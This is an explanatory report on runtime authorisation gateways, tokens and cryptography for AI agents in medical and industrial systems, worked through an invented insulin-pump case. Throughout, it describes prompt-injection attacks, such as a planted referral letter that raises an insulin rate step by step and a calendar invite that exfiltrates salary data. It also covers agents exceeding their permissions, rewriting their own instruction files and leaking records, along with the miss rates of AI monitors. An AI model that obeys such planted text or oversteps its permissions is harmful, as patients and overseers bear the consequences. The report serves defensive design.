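# Runtime authorisation and encryption for AI agents in medical and safety-critical systems

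## How an AI agent's request becomes an action, and where it can be checked

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent also sends requests to other programs that look up records, place orders or change the settings of machines. The machine might be a hospital infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate, or a valve in a chemical plant. Runtime authorisation means deciding whether to allow each action when the agent attempts it, not just once when somebody installs the agent or logs it in. Encryption and related techniques stop outsiders from reading a request or changing it unnoticed on its way to the machine.

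In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) review sixty years of access control designs and argue that all of them assumed the possible requests were fixed in advance by code the owner trusted. A conventional program that adjusts a pump makes only the calls its programmers wrote. An AI agent breaks this assumption because it picks its tools, their order and the values as it runs, so nobody can list its requests beforehand. The same task can also need very different access depending on the agent's plan. In one of Wei and Xiong's examples, an agent could draft a report locally from approved records, or it could send those records to an outside analysis service.

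### What agents may do in hospitals in 2026

Medical AI agents mostly prepare work that a person then finishes. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records to acute-care hospitals, has a charting tool that listens to a visit, drafts the note and sets up other documentation for the clinician to review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). TechTarget reports that the tool also queues up orders. Oracle's agent for nurses handles voice search, summaries and bedside charting, according to Pennic's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (2026). At BJC and WashU, a health system and medical school in St. Louis, AI drafts replies to patients' messages but never sends them, and a director there quoted by WashU IT says that nothing is automated without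 a clinician's approval.

Interviews also support this. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025. They concluded that healthcare agents work under "near-total human oversight", whatever their marketing suggests. The sample is small and the interviews are about a year old, but the products on sale in 2026 fit this description.

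AI agents will get more independence in paperwork first. Epic's *Real Results Right Now* announces that its billing AI will complete coding sessions and insurance appeals on its own, within guardrails each organisation sets. Epic is also giving early adopters a platform for building their own agents without writing code, and plans to make it widely available in 2027. One of the first agents built on it, at ECU Health, summarises patient transfer requests.

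The most permissive arrangement is outside hospitals, in Utah, where an AI service called Doctronic has renewed prescriptions under a state pilot since January 2026. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains the legal basis: the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company as long as it keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms. In each group of medicines, physicians review the first 250 requests before any prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system runs on its own. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published after the first five months' results came out in May, still described doctors as part of the process. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January through September, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic's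 *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) repeats from the Utah broadcaster KUER. That count does not distinguish refused requests from those referred to a doctor or abandoned by the patient.

A second Utah pilot goes further and lets an AI system issue first prescriptions, though only for acne treatments applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a physician reviews prescriptions daily after the system has issued them, and after that checks a weekly sample. The company says the system can select only from preapproved treatments, which is a further control on what it can prescribe. It is less clear whether these pilots are lawful. State and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated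 Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive only its own rules.

### A worked example: insulin by pump

None of these systems changes the rate of a drug infusion already in progress. The example below makes such a change so that it can show every control in use. Its values are invented and are not clinical guidance.

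A physician lets an agent adjust one patient's intravenous insulin for 12 hours. The agent may change the rate by at most 1 unit of insulin per hour at a time, and may never set it above 10 units per hour. The pump is running at 2.0 units per hour. A sound request would raise the rate to 2.5, but a faulty one with the decimal point missing would ask for 25. That rate could lower the patient's blood sugar enough to cause a seizure, coma or death.

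An AI agent's mistakes in medical and safety-critical systems often can't be undone, for example when it gives a patient insulin or vents a gas. For this reason, Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of agent designs, recommends sorting actions by reversibility and impact. A read-only query then runs with little checking, while an irreversible action needs more evidence or a person's confirmation.

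But extra checking takes time, and delay can do harm too, so a control that refuses every doubtful request is not automatically safe. A patient whose blood sugar is climbing needs the higher insulin rate, and an overheating reactor needs its coolant valve open. Delay matters even for routine prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the risk of AI renewals against an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines.

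Whether a request is safe can also depend on the particular patient or process. A rate of 2.5 may be right for this patient now but wrong for the patient in the next bed, or for this one after a missed meal. The Utah memorandum makes a similar point about renewals. A pharmacy's dispensing record shows what a patient collected, but the decision may depend on a recent kidney test that appears only in the full medical record. The memorandum recommended that Doctronic urge patients to release that record or take a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline both. Its reasoning was that a stricter rule would add little safety, partly because the pilot's list of about 190 drugs already excluded injectables, such as insulin, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

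### The path from model output to physical effect

Xu describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent's program collects an observation, retrieves stored information, obtains a proposed action from the model, validates the proposal and executes it, and the result feeds the next round. In the insulin case, one turn of that loop reaches the patient like this:

1. The model produces text. The agent's program has supplied it with the physician's instruction, recent blood sugar readings and the current pump rate. The output is only a proposal, and the program can still discard it.
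2. The program turns the proposal into a tool call, a structured request to another program. This one names the tool, the patient, the pump and the new rate. The program can reject a call that has a missing field, an unknown tool or a word where a number belongs. It won't reject 25 on those grounds, since 25 is a perfectly good number.
3. A gateway receives the call. This is the program through which every tool call has to pass. It establishes which agent sent the call, applies the policy (the written rules, here including the physician's permission) and forwards or refuses it.
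4. The hospital system takes over. It may be the electronic health record or the server that manages the pumps. It has accounts and permissions of its own, so it can refuse as well. If it accepts, it translates the call into a command in the pump's format.
5. The pump checks where the command came from and whether it arrived intact, compares the rate with any safety limit, meaning a bound on the dose enforced outside the AI model, and changes the speed of its motor.
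6. Insulin enters the vein and blood sugar starts to fall. No check helps any more. A nurse can stop the pump and give glucose, but that is treatment.

A request follows the same steps in an industrial plant. A control server takes the place of the hospital system, and a programmable logic controller (a small industrial computer that drives valves and motors) takes the place of the pump's electronics.

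Checks early on the path have more information to use, but they are easier to bypass than later ones. The gateway can hold the physician's permission, so it can refuse a request made in the thirteenth hour. The pump may hold only the drug, the rate and its own limits, which would give it no basis for refusing that request. But a command that bypasses the gateway must still pass the pump's checks.

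Restrictions also tend to get lost between the stages. Wei and Xiong give the example of a policy that permits sending one particular summary to Alice. The policy becomes a credential that permits sending mail, and then a check that the credential is valid. Each stage verifies something, but none enforces the original restriction. In the insulin case, "raise this patient's rate by at most 1" could become "may set pump rates" and then "valid login", and a request for 25 would pass the last two.

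### Authentication, authorisation and the cryptography around them

Authentication means proving who or what sent a request, or that a message is unaltered and comes from a known source. A person can do this with a password, while a program usually uses a secret key or a digital certificate.

Authorisation means deciding whether an identified sender may take a particular action. It depends on authentication but is a separate step. The gateway can verify that a request came from the insulin agent and still refuse it because it concerns another patient or specifies 25 units.

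Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It keeps the patient's name and dose from anyone listening on the network. Encryption alone does not show who sent the message, and with some methods an attacker can alter the scrambled text without being able to read it. Modern protocols therefore combine encryption with an integrity check, which detects such changes.

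A message authentication code, or MAC, is one such check. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender computes a short value from the key and the message, and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the computation and compares the two values. If someone has changed 2.5 to 25 in transit, they won't match. Anyone who can check a MAC can also make one, so it cannot be used to settle a dispute over which of the two parties wrote the message.

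A digital signature removes that weakness by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key for producing signatures and publishes a matching public key that can only check them. If the physician signs the 12-hour permission, the gateway, the pump and a later investigator can all confirm that it was signed with the physician's key. Signatures generally take more computation than MACs, which matters on small devices.

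None of these techniques bears on whether the dose is right. A request for 25 can arrive encrypted, intact and with a valid signature.

### The reference monitor

In computer security, the ideal checker on such a path has been called a reference monitor since the 1970s. Every action must pass through it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works correctly. A gateway is an attempt to build one for tool calls.

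Agents make each condition harder to meet. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company, built on a framework called OpenClaw that gives agents unrestricted command-line access by default. An agent with a command line and an open network could skip the gateway and contact a hospital server directly, so the network has to block every route except the gateway. Maiti's design does this with a list of permitted destinations for each type of agent. OpenClaw agents can also rewrite the files that hold their own operating instructions, so a rule in those files ("never exceed 10 units per hour") is not tamper-proof. Finally, a large language model is too big to verify the way an engineer can verify a few hundred lines of code. The checker should therefore be ordinary software that doesn't include the model.

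Wei and Xiong add two conditions that were taken for granted in the classical idea. First, the monitor's input must be clean, because anyone who can write into the agent's working context can influence a decision based on text from it. Second, the monitor must check effects, because permission to use a mail tool doesn't restrict what is sent or to whom, and permission to use a pump tool allows a setting of 25 as well as 2.5. They propose granting an agent a set of permitted consequences for one task instead of a list of tools. They prove properties of this model but have not yet measured it in use.

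### Five ways it goes wrong

The simplest failure is a model error with no attacker involved, such as dropping a decimal point or using the wrong patient's reading. Chaining agents together can make such errors more common. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on medical systems in which agents that rarely made things up when working alone did so at rates approaching 14% in a pipeline, because earlier agents' mistakes left later ones without reliable information.

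In prompt injection, someone puts instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent will follow them. A referral letter in the patient's file might contain a line telling the agent to raise the insulin rate by 1 unit per hour every ten minutes until it reaches 10 units per hour. Each increase would stay within both of the physician's limits. Maiti considers the weakness structural because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Wei and Xiong conclude that the defence belongs in the authorisation layer, because making models more resistant to injection may never be enough.

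Stolen credentials let an attacker act as the agent or the physician. Maiti found 12 access keys in one agent's start-up file, and a second agent's credential file that any process on the machine could read. He is reporting on his own deployment, so his success figures call for some caution, but there is little reason to doubt the faults he admits. Attackers don't always need credentials. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey which found that 40.55% of 7,973 live servers offering tools to agents over the internet required no authentication.

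Least privilege, the practice of giving each user or program only the access its task needs, limits the damage when another part of the system fails. The insulin agent needs one patient's blood sugar, pump rate and perhaps meals and kidney function. It doesn't need psychiatric notes or the records of other patients on the ward. Maiti recounts an experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which an agent gave 124 email records to a person who was not its owner and had only asked in the right way.

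The last failure is a command that someone alters on the way or that takes effect twice. An attacker can make a command take effect again by resending a genuine old message, which is called a replay. Suppose an attacker records the command "set to 2.5", and the physician later lowers the rate to 1.5. Replaying the command puts the rate back to 2.5, a change of exactly 1, which is within the limits. A command can also be repeated by accident. If the pump's confirmation gets lost and the agent retries "raise by 0.5", the pump applies the increase twice and the rate ends up at 3.0.

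The table matches types of control to these failures. "Main" means the control addresses the failure directly, and "partly" means it catches some cases or reduces the harm. A token is a short-lived digital credential that specifies what its holder may do.

| Control | Model error | Prompt injection | Stolen credentials | Needless access to records | Altered or repeated command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
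| Authorisation of each tool call | partly | main | partly | partly | no |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | no | partly | main | partly | no |
| Limits on which records the agent can read | no | partly | partly | main | no |
| Encryption | no | no | partly | no | no |
| Signature or MAC, with a counter or time stamp | no | no | no | no | main |
| Safety limit on dose or setting | main | partly | partly | no | partly |
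| Human approval | partly | partly | partly | no | no |

The authorisation check and the fixed limits do not stop every unsafe request. Both stop the request for 25, which exceeds the ceiling of 10 and the maximum step of 1. But they allow a request for 2.5 when the patient's blood sugar is already falling, because it breaks none of the physician's rules. Stopping that request requires either a limit that the system calculates from the latest reading or a nurse who has seen the reading.

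## How a gateway decides whether a tool call may proceed

A gateway can allow a tool call, narrow it by forwarding a reduced version, refuse it, or escalate it to a person. The choice depends on the written policy and on the facts the gateway can collect before the call takes effect.

### One decision, step by step

For the insulin agent, a decision runs like this:

1. The gateway intercepts the call. The server that manages the pumps accepts commands only from the gateway, so the agent's program has to send the call there and wait.
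2. It identifies the agent and the physician for whom the agent acts.
3. It reads the arguments, which are the values inside the call. Here they are the patient, the pump and the new rate. It puts them into a standard form and rejects the call if one is missing or has the wrong type.
4. It fetches context: the pump's current rate, the patient on that pump, the time, and the calls the agent has already made.
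5. It evaluates the policy against all of this.
6. It forwards, narrows, refuses or escalates the call, and records the decision with its reason.

The gateway has to get the context from the hospital's own systems. If it relied on the agent for the pump's current rate, a faulty agent could report 5.0 when the true rate was 2.0, then request 6.0. The jump of 4 would look like a permitted step of 1. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes this as a general weakness of policies that depend on facts about a request. Without a reliable source for a fact, the gateway either refuses too many requests or relies on the model it should be controlling.

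Narrowing a request works well when the agent is reading data. If it requests a whole patient record, the gateway can return only the blood sugar results. Narrowing works badly for doses, because a gateway that cut a request for 25 down to 3.0, the largest permitted step, would replace an obvious mistake with a plausible rate that neither the physician nor the agent had chosen. Refusing the request and giving the reason is safer, since the agent can then correct the decimal point and try again.

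*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives the full 15-line procedure for one gateway, the Open Agent Passport. The gateway refuses a call if the agent's registration is inactive, the tool is missing from the agent's list, no policy exists for that tool, the agent's owner hasn't passed the required identity checks, or the call breaks any rule in the policy. If none of these applies, it checks whether the call needs a person's approval. It allows the call only if no earlier step has stopped it. This is deny by default, which means refusing whatever the policy does not expressly permit. The March 2026 specification included escalation to a person for approval, but the published software did not yet, so anyone who needed it had to build it separately.

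### The insulin policy

The physician's permission from the worked example fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
permission = stored_permission(call.agent)

allow set_pump_rate only if
    now is before permission.end                           (12 hours)
    and call.patient = permission.patient
    and patient_on(call.pump) = permission.patient
    and call.rate is between 0 and 10
    and call.rate differs from current_rate(call.pump) by at most 1

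if a value is missing or a lookup fails: refuse
for any other call: refuse
```

Suppose the permission covers patient A, who is on pump 4. Three hours in, the agent asks to set pump 4 to 2.5 for patient A. The gateway allows the call because the permission has not expired, the patient matches, the hospital's records show patient A on pump 4, 2.5 is under the ceiling, and the change is 0.5.

If the agent mixes up two patients and asks to set pump 5 to 2.5 for patient B, the gateway refuses because the patient doesn't match, even if the rate is sensible. A harder mistake to catch is a request that names patient A but pump 5. A policy that checked only the patient field would allow it, and patient B would get the insulin. The line with `patient_on` catches this if the hospital's record of which pump serves which patient is up to date. If a nurse moves the pump and nobody records the change,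 the gateway will check the call against the wrong patient.

The gateway will still allow a call if the agent uses patient B's blood sugar to work out a new pump rate for patient A. The call has the right patient and the right pump, and nothing in it shows whose blood sugar the rate was based on.

### Permission by role, attribute, task and sequence

The oldest and simplest method assigns permissions to roles. Nurses on a ward may set pumps, so an agent with the nurse's role may set them too. Hospitals already manage staff access this way, and it is easy to administer. But the role covers every pump on the ward and every rate, so it would allow both the request for patient B and the request for a rate of 25.

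The pseudocode above instead uses attributes, which are facts about the agent, the patient, the time and the values in the call. This is much stricter, but with the pump at 2.0 it still permits any rate from 1.0 to 3.0, whatever the physician intended. Permission by task prevents this by allowing only the calls that the current instruction requires. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that a spending cap of $500 does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when its user said to pay $100. OAuth, the standard way for one web service to let another act for a user, normally grants permission for a whole type of action, such as "transfer".

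A gateway can also check a call against earlier events. It might require a blood sugar reading from the last half hour before any change of rate, or limit the total rise over two hours. The second rule would stop the attack described earlier, in which a planted referral letter tells the agent to raise the rate by 1 every ten minutes. Even without an attacker, agents seem to make calls in the wrong order often. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a rule-based guard on simulated tasks, and the guard stopped 411 such calls. In most of them, the agent had not yet authenticated the customer or read the relevant record.

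Sequence rules need a count shared across agents. Wei and Xiong describe two agents that are each permitted one purchase and so make two. Similarly, if two agents control one pump and each may raise its rate by up to 2 units per hour within a two-hour period, together they could raise it by 4. The gateway has to keep one total for the pump and reserve each increase against it before forwarding the call. Otherwise, two calls that arrive together could both pass and exceed the limit.

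Surapani and colleagues conclude that no established method suits agents on its own and that a gateway will have to combine several. A hospital could use roles to decide which agents may access pumps at all, and attributes, tasks and history to decide whether to allow each call.

### When harmless calls do harm together

Suppose one agent raises a patient's insulin from 2.0 to 3.0, and a second agent, which manages nutrition, pauses the same patient's tube feed before a scan. Each call is within its agent's policy and might be fine alone, but together they can cause dangerously low blood sugar. A gateway that checks each call separately would allow both. To catch the problem, it needs a history for each patient as well as for each agent, and a rule that connects insulin with feeding.

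A sequence of permissible calls can also leak data. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes an agent with one tool for querying a database and another for updating projects on GitHub, an outside website. Both tools are harmless, but calling them in that order can send private records to GitHub. The ToolGuardian system turns evidence about each tool into simple facts, such as "reads sensitive data" or "sends data out", then applies logic rules to those facts, the task and earlier calls. For example, a rule can block an agent from sending anything out after it has read sensitive data, unless the task allows it.

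Ravindran and Deochake tested the effect of rules about combinations of calls by removing them from a version of the policy that they had written as ordinary program code. With the full rules, the code judged all 20 test scenarios correctly. Without the combination rules, it still judged all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed 4 of the 8 multi-step ones.

It is harder to control what an agent learns in total. An assistant allowed to read a calendar, a location history and a mailbox can infer facts that none of the three contains. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in their sources that limits this accumulated knowledge according to the task.

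### Tracking where each argument came from

The planted referral letter works because the agent copies a value from it into a tool call. If the gateway tracks where each argument came from, it can refuse the copied value without recognising the letter as an attack.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gateway that checks where the values in a tool call came from. Whoever writes the policy lists the arguments that need protection and marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instruction and selected database fields, and free text as untrusted. As the agent works, the gateway records which values each source has supplied. It refuses a call if the value of a protected argument appears only in untrusted material. For example, if a letter contains an instruction to send a patient's results to an unfamiliar address, the gateway refuses the call because the address appears nowhere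 else. It would accept the address if the physician's instruction also included it.

Origin is one of seven conditions that AGENTCAP checks in order. The others are that the gateway has not suspended the agent, the tool is on the list, the policy permits the agent's stated purpose, the agent's record of past behaviour is good enough, the agent has completed the required earlier steps, and the call wouldn't give it a forbidden combination of powers. If all seven hold, the gateway issues a token for that one action. In the sample banking policy, the token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

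Origin tracking suits names, addresses and account numbers. An insulin rate is harder to track because the agent calculates it, so a value such as 2.5 may not appear in any document. AGENTCAP refuses a protected value that trusted sources don't support, so a hospital would have to leave the rate unprotected or stop the agent from calculating it. Short numbers could also match by accident. For example, a planted rate of 3.0 might pass because an unrelated laboratory result was also 3.0.

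Sharma and colleagues' system can handle calculated values, as long as the instruction says how to calculate them. Suppose the physician signs this instruction: "If patient A's latest blood sugar is above 12 mmol/L, raise pump 4 by 0.5 units per hour." Applied to the insulin case, their method would go as follows:

1. The pump server has its own AI model translate the instruction into a short program in a very restricted language. The server never runs the program. Ordinary software extracts from it the one call to expect, which is to set pump 4 to its current rate plus 0.5, provided that patient A's reading is above 12.
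2. The agent asks the laboratory server for the reading. The server returns 14, along with a signed statement that this is patient A's latest blood sugar.
3. The agent asks the pump server for a rate of 2.5 and attaches the signed reading.
4. The pump server checks the signature, confirms that 14 is above 12, adds 0.5 to 2.0 and compares the result with the request. They match, so it accepts.

A request for 2.6 would not match. A request with patient B's reading attached would not match either, so this design catches the mix-up that the insulin policy missed. Calls that don't match go to the user for approval.

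The method depends on precise instructions. An instruction such as "Keep her blood sugar between 8 and 10 overnight" leaves the rate to the agent's judgement. The system treats any value that an AI model chooses as unpredictable, so no call can match it and every adjustment would go to the physician. Sharma and colleagues assume that the user's instruction is unambiguous and that the user reads it carefully before signing, though the second assumption may be the weaker of the two on a busy ward.

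### What the tests found

All the tests in the table used synthetic, non-clinical tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent are public collections of simulated office, banking and travel work with planted instructions. Sharma and colleagues extended AgentDojo with shopping tasks and made the hostile calls themselves by changing amounts and recipients, calling tools the task didn't need, or skipping conditions. Ravindran and Deochake wrote their own scenarios.

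| System | Test set | Attacks or unsafe calls | Legitimate work affected | Added delay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTCAP (Suresh and Gao) | AgentDojo: 97 ordinary tasks, 949 attacked runs | Successful attacks fell from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o, and from 33.23% to 0% with GPT-5.4 | Completion without an attack fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points | Under 0.2 milliseconds for each check |
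| AGENTCAP (Suresh and Gao) | InjecAgent: 51 ordinary tasks, 1,054 attacked runs | From 23.24% to 8.63% with GPT-4o, and from 11.95% to 0% with GPT-5.4 | Completion without an attack fell by 3.9 and 2.0 points | As above |
| ToolGuardian (Ravindran and Deochake) | 20 scenarios drawing on 16 tools | Refused every unsafe scenario | Allowed every harmless one | Negligible for logic rules, with no time given |
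| Beyond OAuth (Sharma and colleagues) | 100 tasks, 634 hostile calls | Stopped all 634 | None with fully specified tasks; 29 of 100 needed the user's approval in their original wording | $0.002 to $0.038 per task for the AI translation |

The AGENTCAP results are the most informative of these because Suresh and Gao fixed their policies before the tests and took the tasks and attacks from other researchers. However, they ran each condition only once and did not test attackers who adapt to the gateway. They compared AGENTCAP with Progent, an earlier system in which an AI model writes new rules for each task. Progent stopped about as many attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 68.04% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78.35% for AGENTCAP. Progent's rules often allowed only the argument values that the model had anticipated.

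A hospital would need to take care with AGENTCAP's score for an agent's past behaviour. The score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% with every refusal, and the sample banking policy requires 0.8 for sending money. One refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and under the published formula the agent then needs about 80 normal calls to return to 0.8. That might be acceptable at a bank, but an insulin agent with the same settings would lose permission to control the pump after one refusal over a misplaced decimal point, even if the patient's blood sugar was rising.

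ToolGuardian's perfect score deserves less weight because Ravindran and Deochake report that they developed the scenarios together with the rules. The score mainly shows that the software follows its rules. The system did less well at deciding which tools to admit before anyone uses them. Given all the available evidence, its logic rules rejected 7 of 8 malicious tools, but they also rejected 2 of 8 harmless ones and restricted the other 6 harmless ones.

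Sharma and colleagues' evidence that their method stops attacks is more convincing than their evidence that it is convenient to use. The hostile calls in their test differ from the instruction by design, so an exact comparison should catch every one. The 29 original tasks that needed approval are probably closer to ordinary use, because people do write instructions like "add her to the necessary channels". The translation step could also fail on harder instructions. Two of the researchers checked the expected calls for all 100 tasks by hand and found no errors, and they argue that a mistranslation would nearly always cause an unnecessary approval request rather than let a bad call through.

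### Fixed rules or a second AI model as judge

The gateways described so far use fixed rules to make their final decision. The alternative is to have a second AI model read each proposed call and assess whether it is acceptable. Researchers and companies disagree about how much to rely on such a model.

Supporters of fixed rules argue that a rule gives the same result every time, that auditors can read it, and that persuasion can't change its result. Uchibeke tested the claim about persuasion in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under the strictest one. However, Uchibeke founded the company behind the system, and the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so it would have blocked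 legitimate transfers too. The contest shows that persuasion doesn't work on a fixed rule, but it doesn't measure how well a rule can separate good requests from bad ones.

Fixed rules are also faster than an AI classifier. In *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a small classifier took 74.5 milliseconds on average to decide whether to permit an agent's action, while the fixed rules took 0.01 milliseconds. Either is quick enough for an insulin pump, where a change takes minutes to have an effect. Some industrial control loops run much faster, and there the classifier's delay could matter.

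One argument for an AI judge is that nobody can write down every rule. A fixed rule can check that a message goes to an approved clinic, but it can't easily tell whether the message's free text reveals another patient's diagnosis. Another is that an AI judge can reduce the number of approvals people have to give. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users of the company's programming agent had to approve each command and over time stopped paying close attention, so auto mode has an AI classifier make most of those decisions.

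Measurements of that classifier vary widely. According to Anthropic's figures, as repeated by the blog gu-log (2026), it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, and missed 17% of 52 real cases of the agent going too far and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. In an outside stress test, summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. The testers built their scenarios to vary the possible damage and the riskiness of the setting, so these rates don't describe everyday use, but they suggest that the miss rate can exceed 17%.

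Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the company strengthened the classifier after internal and outside testing, and made auto mode the default on several plans from 14 August 2026, while leaving it optional for enterprise customers. The strengthened classifier may have lower error rates. Anthropic warned in its original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intention is ambiguous or when it lacks context about the user's systems; both conditions are common in hospitals.

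Health privacy may be a particular weakness for small judges. Hu and colleagues' classifier was right in 93.72% of their main set of 7,033 cases, but in only 39.25% of a separate set of 107 cases about HIPAA, the United States health privacy law, which is worse than tossing a coin. It also followed rule changes imperfectly, whereas an edit to a fixed rule takes effect at once. When the researchers edited a rule to change the correct answer, the classifier's policy judgement was right both before and after the edit in 21 of 30 cases.

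Hu and colleagues compared the classifier with a language model that generates its verdict as text. The classifier needed 1.33 seconds of review per task, against 4.80 for the language model, but the agent completed less of its normal work under the classifier. Neither let through a policy violation in the simulated tasks. Both worked alongside fixed rules about the scope of the task, so the absence of violations isn't due to the AI models alone.

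In the most direct comparison, Ravindran and Deochake gave the same facts and 20 scenarios to logic rules, ordinary program code and an AI model, and all three judged every scenario correctly. When they removed the explicit rules from the AI model's instructions and left only the facts, it judged 15 of the 20 correctly, refusing four harmless scenarios and allowing one unsafe one. In this small test, the AI model's accuracy depended heavily on rules someone had already written.

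*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) finds that fixed checks help when the system's recorded state is enough to decide the rule, the tool would otherwise accept the forbidden action, and the agent is likely to attempt it. In other cases they are redundant or insufficient. The insulin policy meets these conditions, since patient, pump, time and rate are all on record. An AI judge could help decide whether a referral letter contains too much detail, which the recorded state doesn't show.

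Fixed rules and an AI classifier can also work together. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how the company Gusto sends its agents' tool calls through a gateway with its own restrictions before the classifier checks them. For medical devices, which check can overrule the other matters more than which runs first. A mistaken classifier may delay treatment if it can only refuse or escalate, but if it can overrule a fixed limit, it could allow a call that the limit should block. Hu and colleagues' design is the safer kind, because the classifier cannot overturn a refusal from the fixed rules.

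### What cloud providers' permission systems cover

Many hospitals and plants will run agents on a large cloud platform that already has a permission system. Surapani and colleagues examined three such systems in their review, which runs to mid-2026. Amazon's lets an administrator choose which groups of tools an agent may use, and it checks permissions on every call. Google's attaches a separate credential to each tool, and Microsoft's gives the agent's program an identity with roles. All three are good at establishing which program is calling and which broad functions it may use.

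The platform's credential identifies the program but not the person behind it or the task, so the check cannot compare the call with what the user asked for. The check also doesn't cover what the agent has just read or done. When one agent on Amazon's platform calls another, the second agent works with the permissions of its platform role, not a reduced share of what the user delegated. For the insulin agent, such a platform could confirm that the program may call the pump-setting function, but the hospital itself would have to add checks on patient, step size, time limit and history.

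Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent research systems against a model that covers grants of authority, planning, delegation, data flow and changes over time. They found strong solutions for each part, but no system that covered all five.

### What gets past the gateway

A gateway has no effect on a call that never reaches it. Uchibeke's guarantees depend on the agent's software always running the check before a tool, and Wei and Xiong's proofs depend on every effect passing a checkpoint. Surapani and colleagues give an example of how easily this can fail, in which a calendar invitation tells an agent to email salary details to an outside address. A guard beside the main model can block the email, but not if a helper agent calls the email tool directly. A checkpoint at the email service would intercept that call, but without information about the task it would have to either allow this message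 or refuse all outside mail. Surapani and colleagues recommend checks in both places.

An update may also give a tool a new side effect without changing its name or arguments, and the gateway will keep approving calls under the old description. Wei and Xiong propose that suppliers issue a signed list of each tool's possible effects with every version. They concede that such a list can only be an estimate for an outside service. If the list omits an effect, the protection fails without any sign.

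Wrong or incomplete policies are probably the more common problem. Suresh and Gao traced the attacks that still succeeded against AGENTCAP to three causes. Some attacks only needed the agent to say something, which a tool gateway can't prevent. In others, the policy didn't protect the argument the attacker chose, or didn't mark the field containing the planted value as untrusted. *NOMOS* (2026), which converts written policies into checks on tool calls, reports similar gaps. One attack added a calendar event because the check was weaker than the policy clause it came from. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy didn't prohibit this.

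A policy can also be too strict. Using their analysis program, Suresh and Gao found that one of their own policies made it impossible to delete a customer, because two of its rules contradicted each other. The insulin policy above has a similar fault, since it limits every change, up or down, to 1 unit per hour. If the pump is running at 6.0 units per hour and the patient's blood sugar is dropping fast, the right response may be to stop the insulin, but the gateway would block this. Allowing any decrease would fix that but create another danger, since some patients with type 1 diabetes become seriously ill within hours if their insulin stops. A programmer can't settle this without a physician. Ravindran and Deochake point out that "determinism is not the same as correctness", because a fixed rule with a mistake in it gives the same wrong result every time.

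Finally, a call can satisfy a sound policy and still be medically wrong. Wei and Xiong prove that, under their assumptions, planted text cannot make an agent exceed its permissions. But planted text can still influence which permitted action the agent takes, and so can an honest error. Suppose a nurse draws blood from an arm receiving a glucose drip, and the sample shows a high blood sugar that the patient doesn't have. The laboratory signs the result, the agent uses the right patient's reading, and the increase to 2.5 follows the physician's instruction exactly, so the gateway allows it. A second sample from the other arm would reveal the mistake, but none of the rules above requires one.

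## Credentials, delegation and tamper-evident records

The insulin policy compares each call with a permission that the gateway has on file, so the gateway has to know which agent is calling and who gave it permission. The pump server has no copy of the file, so it also needs a way to confirm what the physician allowed. A credential is anything a program presents as evidence of its identity or permissions, such as a password, secret key, certificate or token. A token can carry the physician's restrictions along with the request, which helps prevent them from being lost between stages, a problem Wei and Xiong described.

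### What an insulin token contains

An authorisation server issues the tokens. In the example, it stores the physician's 12-hour permission and signs a new token each time the agent needs to change the rate. The pump server then checks every field and refuses the call if any check fails.

| Field | Value in the example | What the pump server checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The hospital's authorisation server | The signature matches that server's public key, and the server is on the list of trusted issuers |
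| Intended receiver | The pump server | The name is its own |
| Agent | Insulin agent, acting for the physician | The agent is a known one, and the call comes from it |
| Patient | An internal number for patient A | The call names the same patient, and hospital records show that patient on the pump |
| Action | Set pump rate | The call uses exactly this tool |
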